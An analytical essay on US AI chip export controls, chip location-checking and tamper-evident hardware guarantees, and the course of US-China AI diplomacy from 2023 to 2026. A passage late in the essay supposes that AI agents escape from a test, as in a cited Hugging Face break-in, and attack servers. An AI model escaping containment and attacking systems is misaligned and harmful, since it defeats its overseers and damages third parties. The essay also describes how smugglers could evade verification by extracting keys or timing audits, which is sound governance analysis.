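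A server in Singapore could check the approximate location of a chip in a data centre 30 kilometres away in Johor, southern Malaysia, by timing its reply. Light moves through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so the journey there and back takes 0.3 milliseconds. If network equipment and the chip's own calculation add 1.7 milliseconds, the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds. Even in a vacuum, light travels only about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. China's nearest province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Hainan or in Shenzhen, which is farther away.

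A slow answer proves much less. If it takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the server. That range includes Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, but a chip in Johor on a congested network could be just as slow. The verifier would have to test again, use several servers in different places, or send someone to look. The method is also weaker near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the answer came back within about 0.9 milliseconds.

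A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so relaying the question to a distant chip doesn't help. But if the smuggler extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen, any computer in Johor can answer in that chip's place. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key, and the survey cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. That is very little compared with the value of the smuggling it might reveal.

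### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some check of this kind for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern". Commerce could choose location signals, but it could also accept periodic audits or another permitted method.

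Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move servers back before they are counted, which is why nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits. She also thinks a year is much too long given how fast AI is developing. Both objections seem fair, though Commerce could address them in its regulations.

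The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's conduct since then supports his account. On 30 November it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

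If the defence bill passes with the act in it, tracking of newly exported chips will probably begin within a year or two. It won't cover the smuggled chips already in China, and it will show the US government where chips are but not what anyone does with them.

### Guarantees about what a chip does

Hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to supply that missing information. In one design, a small "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed case and monitors all data and instructions going into and out of the chip. It keeps a signed record of the work, which an inspector can check without seeing the model or the training data. If someone opens the case, the processor erases its keys. Another design spreads off-switches across the chip, each of which stops part of the chip unless a regulator renews its licence. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million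 transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

Counting operations is the simplest of these guarantees, but a chip's count alone doesn't show whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions. In a ninety-day training run of 10^26 operations on 32,500 H100s, each chip performs about 3 × 10^21 operations. A chip that answers questions for ninety days at the same intensity performs just as many. The record would also have to show which chips worked together and on what sort of job, so designers want a processor that monitors data in addition to a simple counter.

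This would be the first check in the table to cover safety. A laboratory could prove that it had stayed below an agreed limit or run a required test before continuing. The proof would be equally useful to either government if both trusted the hardware.

### Why China might distrust American checks

That trust would be hard to get, as the Chinese internet regulator's suspicions about the H20 in 2025 suggest. A chip that reports its location may reveal to a foreign government where a sensitive data centre is. If Nvidia controls the keys and software updates, Chinese officials can't rule out that a later update will turn a reporting feature into one that disables the chip.

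Governments that suspect deliberate weaknesses in a hardware design can cite a possible precedent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on hardware-enabled guarantees, mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think an open review of an existing design, with a reason given for each choice, could remove many such doubts about software and circuits. Physical seals are harder to assess, and a sufficiently suspicious government might insist on jointly designing new ones from the start.

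For governments that can't work together even on that, they suggest designing the chip so that neither side has to trust the other. Each side would make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, every instruction would pass through both, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. An American back door would then be useless without a matching Chinese one. They suggest this might raise the overhead from perhaps 5 per cent to 10 per cent, which a buyer of frontier chips could probably bear.

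Both sides would also have to watch the factories, because a good design is no help if someone alters it during production. Inspectors could take finished devices at random and examine them in detail. If they test one in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 altered devices has a 63 per cent chance of getting caught:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

Random testing is much better at exposing a secret training run than at stopping a model from leaking. A run of 10^26 operations needs 32,500 devices, so detection is practically certain. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a finished model out of a protected data centre, and random testing would almost certainly miss it.

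The US government would have the same doubts about guarantees in Huawei's chips, especially because the Chinese state could tamper with a whole production run at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this a more serious threat than a state taking chips apart one at a time, which is too slow to do to thousands of them. It argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Inspectors would still need permission to enter the buildings where the chips are kept.

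The Chip Security Act is concerned only with whether a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't, so it does not depend on China's trust. Nvidia could satisfy it with a secret design that only Nvidia and the US government can check. A design that foreign experts could also check would serve the same purpose and might later be acceptable in an agreement with China, but it would be much easier to adopt now than after Nvidia has shipped millions of chips with the secret one.

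## What has happened to cooperation on AI since the controls began

Over four years of diplomacy, China has mostly stayed in talks on AI safety as the United States has tightened its chip controls. Critics of the controls expect them to damage the institutions through which states cooperate on AI, and some of them expect China to withdraw from the talks altogether. A weaker form of the criticism is that the talks continue but achieve less than they would have without the controls. This is much harder to test, because nobody can observe how the talks would have gone otherwise.

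### Control decisions and AI diplomacy since 2023

| When | Chip controls | Cooperation on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | BIS widens its rules (17 October) | China signs the Bletchley declaration; Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks |
| May 2024 | The US revokes some licences to supply Huawei | US-China talks in Geneva |
| November–December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory (2 December) | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear weapons (16 November) |
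| January–February 2025 | BIS issues the Diffusion Rule | Paris summit: China signs the statement, the US does not |
| July–August 2025 | The US allows H20 sales again | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization; the UN creates a scientific panel and a dialogue |
| January–February 2026 | BIS eases its policy on the H200 | Delhi summit: both governments endorse the declaration |
| May 2026 | BIS restates its rule on Chinese-owned firms abroad | Trump and Xi discuss AI guardrails in Beijing |
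| September 2026 | No major change | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access (16 November) | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen (19 November) |

The first big tightening of the controls, in October 2023, came just before the most productive month of US-China AI diplomacy up to that time. The day after BIS widened its rules, President Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing. Officials must have drafted most of it before they saw the new rule. It called for discussions at the United Nations about an international AI institution and opposed the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. Two weeks later, a Chinese vice-minister attended the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Xi and President Biden then met in California and agreed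 that their governments should discuss those risks directly.

The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week after the Commerce Department revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei. By their own accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. In the same year, though, each government backed the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. American officials had been pressing China for such a commitment since at least the spring. BIS announced its memory controls sixteen days after the Lima meeting.

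Under President Trump, the United States has often stayed out of international AI efforts that China supported. It refused to sign the Paris statement, which China signed. The General Assembly created a panel of forty scientists and an annual dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military AI. China supported them, while American officials said they rejected global governance of AI. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Both governments endorsed the Delhi declaration that month, but it was voluntary and committed them to little.

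If the controls were the main obstacle to cooperation, cooperation should also have increased when the US loosened them. No AI safety agreement between the two countries followed the return of the H20 in 2025. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, four months after BIS opened the way for H200 sales, but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The September agreement did come during this looser period, but it also followed a summer of alarming AI incidents, which may explain it better.

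### Complaints and withdrawals

Beijing has cut off talks with Washington several times in recent years and said why. In August 2022, two months before the first chip rule, it cancelled military talks and suspended cooperation on climate because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It made no comparable announcement after the chip rules of 2022, 2023 or 2024. Its formal response to the 2022 rules was a complaint at the World Trade Organization, to which both countries belong.

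But officials can limit cooperation without announcing it. In Geneva, Chinese officials used time set aside for the risks of AI to protest about chips. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led their delegation, which suggests that Beijing treated the meeting as part of its general dispute with Washington. This is probably the clearest case of the controls hindering cooperation, although the Chinese officials did attend, and the nuclear statement followed six months later.

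Military AI is a more ambiguous example. China backed a short call for responsible military use of AI at a conference in The Hague in February 2023, but declined to back a more detailed document at the next one, in Seoul in September 2024. BIS had tightened the controls between the two conferences, but Chinese officials did not publicly blame the chip rules, and a detailed text is harder for any government to accept than a vague one.

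### The September agreement

The two governments discussed AI again in September 2026, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. The discussion was part of trade consultations, and the Chinese side described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, though the Geneva talks took place more than two years earlier.

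Trump played down the prospects for cooperation on AI once Xi had arrived. He said he wanted to leave super intelligence, his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi was meanwhile urging safeguards at the White House, so Trump's description of China's position was at best incomplete.

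Both governments then published lists of what the leaders had agreed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet is nearly identical but uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" throughout. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to use this term. The Chinese list still uses "AI" and doesn't mention any such agreement.

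The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That seems fair, since a dialogue gives officials in each country someone to call and a reason to prepare, and the Geneva talks had included no promise of another meeting.

The incident channel is still mostly undefined. Neither government has explained which incidents are serious enough to report or what a notification would contain (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

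These details would determine whether the channel helped in a case like the July break-in at Hugging Face. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test in the same way and attacked servers in the United States. American officials would need to know quickly whether the Chinese government had ordered the attack, and nothing published so far obliges China to tell them. In 1971, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. A channel also helps only if both governments respond, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

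### The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

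Six days later, BIS issued the remote-access rule, which Bessent's department had helped write. China's commerce ministry replied that the curbs went against what the two leaders had agreed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the ministry also asked the US to settle the dispute through talks.

It's unclear which agreement the ministry meant. None of the eight points on China's September list mentions chips, data centres or export controls. The list commits both countries to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and it extends the results of the trade talks held in Kuala Lumpur in 2025. The deal that followed those talks did cover export controls, since the United States delayed its rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies (Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*). A Chinese official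 could reasonably object that the United States had suspended one rule about such affiliates and then issued another that affected some of the same firms. But the ministry has a stronger case that this went against the spirit of the truce than that it broke the terms, because no published text contains a promise not to restrict remote access.

Xi met Trump on 19 November anyway. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the new rule, the incident channel or a session of the AI dialogue, although the Chinese list had included a promise of an exchange that month. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*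 (2026)).

The meeting shows little more than that a major new control did not end high-level contact. Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies and could hardly have cancelled a meeting with his most powerful guest without spoiling his own summit. He also had a tariff truce to protect.

### What the leaders wrote down and what officials said

After Shenzhen, officials made several claims that went further than anything either government had put in writing. Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a secondary report, gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

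The claims have quite different standing:

| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Written lists from both governments, September |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared speech, 10 November |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's written account of Shenzhen, as Xi's view |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remarks |
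| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview, 20 November |

Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of the trip. In the interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If a general approved an attack and a drone then picked its own targets, that would break the first rule but not the second. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the understanding.

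Even a written statement can mislead if only one side wrote it. After the 2025 truce, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, but China kept the licensing system it had introduced that April. The safest evidence of an AI agreement is therefore matching text from both governments. So far, this exists for the 2024 nuclear statement and for the 2026 dialogue and incident channel.

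### Whether any agreement limits frontier development

Neither of those agreements limits what a laboratory may train. The nuclear statement restricts one use of AI, and the dialogue commits officials only to exchanging views. The Bletchley declaration recognises that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm but sets no threshold above which a developer must stop or submit to inspection. The UN's scientific panel can assess evidence but cannot prescribe policy.

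Companies came closer to cooperating than governments did. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The only Chinese company among them was Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. In January 2025, BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying it had helped modernise China's military. BIS may have been right, and a voluntary promise should not protect a company from the consequences of military work. But other Chinese developers could see that making the same promise as OpenAI and Anthropic had gained Zhipu nothing with the US government.

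In 2026 the United States did not want a government agreement on frontier development, so the lack of one is hard to blame on the chip controls. Trump opposed new guardrails in September and warned against regulation in November. While he opposed limits on American companies, neither a Chinese concession nor a relaxation of the chip rules would have produced a mutual limit. China has not publicly offered to cap its own laboratories' training either. It has asked for human control over AI since 2023, but a government can endorse human control and still let its companies build as large a model as they can.

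### Whether AI institutions have split into blocs

Some institutions do split along US-Chinese lines. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China, launched a network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Three months later, Chinese institutions presented their own counterpart in Paris. The United States has since brought chip suppliers together in Pax Silica, which also does not include China.

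China's largest proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of chips among the obstacles to its development. The controls were clearly part of the argument for the organisation but probably not the whole reason for it, since China had called for an international AI institution in 2023, and Li spoke less than two weeks after the US government decided to let H20 sales resume.

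A new organisation based in Shanghai is not necessarily the centre of a bloc. If it admits American allies and mainly trains officials from poorer countries, it could do work the UN cannot afford. It would become a rival if it required members to adopt Chinese technical standards or produced safety rules for countries that American institutions exclude. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, and an organisation that offers models and training would be a natural extension of that effort. Countries that cannot get enough American chips have more reason to accept such an offer.

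China and most American allies support the UN's scientific panel and the United States opposes it, which doesn't fit the pattern of two blocs. In Paris, the US also refused to sign a statement that France, Japan and China had signed. The US has split from its allies in these forums because it is hostile to international rules, and export controls on China don't explain the split.

### A coercive tool in a weak regime complex

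Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, describe the existing institutions as a weak regime complex. They see promise in the individual institutions but identify three obstacles to substantial cooperation: AI is central to competition between states, many international institutions work badly, and governments disagree about which problems matter most. They doubt that states will create a powerful new AI agency under these conditions, and think it more realistic to give the existing bodies more capacity and better ways of working together, so that progress in one encourages progress in others.

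Belfield thinks the chip controls could eventually supply the penalties that this complex lacks. But a penalty needs a rule to enforce, and none of the declarations China has signed contains an obligation that BIS could enforce by refusing a licence. BIS does not claim to be enforcing those declarations.

For now, the controls stand outside the complex. They could also displace it, depending on how governments divide their attention and trust. Carnegie's researchers warned that rivals might build competing forums, and the safety institutes and the World AI Cooperation Organization are early signs of this. The controls also make AI even more central to the competition between the United States and China, which worsens the first obstacle that Roberts and colleagues identify.

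The way the two governments organise their talks already shows a less obvious kind of displacement. They discussed AI in September as part of trade consultations, and Bessent leads the American side on trade, AI safety and, in practice, chip controls. One advantage is that only an official responsible for all three could offer chips in return for safety commitments. But a quarrel about tariffs or soybeans can now hold up a discussion of how to test models. The older arrangement was not obviously better, since the Geneva talks had a narrower purpose and technology officials led the American side, yet they achieved less.

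The controls might fill a gap in the complex if the dialogue produced a common safety test and suppliers then sold chips only to buyers that passed it. The requirement could start with third countries such as Malaysia or the Emirates, where both American and Chinese companies want to build data centres. But the Chinese government would have to help write the test, or at least accept it, and American laboratories would have to pass it too. Otherwise, Chinese officials could reasonably call it another export restriction.

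### Other causes of the ups and downs

The dates in the table alone cannot show what the controls caused, because so much else was happening. Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted more US-China talks than disputes over chips have, and Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen. Tariffs gave both governments a strong reason to keep meeting in 2026, whatever they thought about AI. The Shenzhen meeting changed no tariffs (China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026)), which left the bargaining to a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the détente.

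The change of administration in January 2025 matters even more for the multilateral record. Biden's officials tightened the controls while seeking AI agreements, whereas Trump's loosened several controls and rejected global governance. The timing alone is therefore not good evidence that looser controls damaged the UN process.

AI also became more frightening, and an incident channel is an obvious response to events such as the Hugging Face break-in. According to Stanciuc, the timing of the November rule had a separate cause in Washington, where calls for tighter curbs grew after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid allegations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The administration probably did not choose the week before Shenzhen as part of a plan for the AI talks.

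China's September list helps separate the effect of the controls from that of a general thaw. Besides AI, it includes cooperation on drugs, a shared position on Iran, tariff cuts and two giant pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If the chip controls had driven China to negotiate about AI, talks on AI would probably have moved faster than those on the other subjects. They moved at about the same pace, which suggests that better relations were the main cause of the progress on AI.

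### What would show that the controls brought China to the table

Supporters of the controls could still be right that a shortage of compute made Beijing more interested in talking. The question is what evidence would distinguish this from a thaw. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that the controls did or did not make China readier to bargain. If they did, the chance of something like the September agreement was perhaps 60 per cent. If they didn't, it was perhaps 50 per cent, because relations were improving anyway. Seeing the agreement should then raise the analyst's confidence only slightly:

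0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.50) ≈ 0.55

A Chinese offer to cap training compute in return for chips would be far more informative. Say that the chance of such an offer is 20 per cent if the controls work as leverage and 2 per cent if they don't:

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 0.91

These figures are only illustrations, but they show why an actual trade would prove far more than an exchange of views. In 2025, Chinese negotiators asked for relief from the memory controls, but they did so in trade talks, where China's leverage came from minerals and markets. There is no public sign that they offered safety commitments in return.

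There would also be stronger evidence that the controls encouraged cooperation if China accepted something it had previously refused, such as inspections of its data centres, soon after a control began to hurt its laboratories, and lost interest once the control was relaxed. It would also help if Chinese officials said in interviews or memoirs that they had sought limits because they expected to fall further behind. The content of an agreement would matter too. Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons requires hardly any AI chips, so a shortage of chips cannot have given China much reason to agree to it. A government that was falling behind in compute would gain more from a limit on the size of training runs.

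The critics' case would also become stronger if Beijing made progress on AI safety conditional on withdrawal of the remote-access rule, or let the dialogue lapse and blamed the rule. Early 2027 should provide a useful comparison, because China's suspensions of its mineral controls run out in January, and data-centre operators have until 17 February to get licences for their existing Chinese customers. If the two governments renewed the trade truce but the AI dialogue stopped, the chip rule would be a much more likely explanation than tariffs. If both broke down in the same month, it would be very hard to tell which dispute was responsible.
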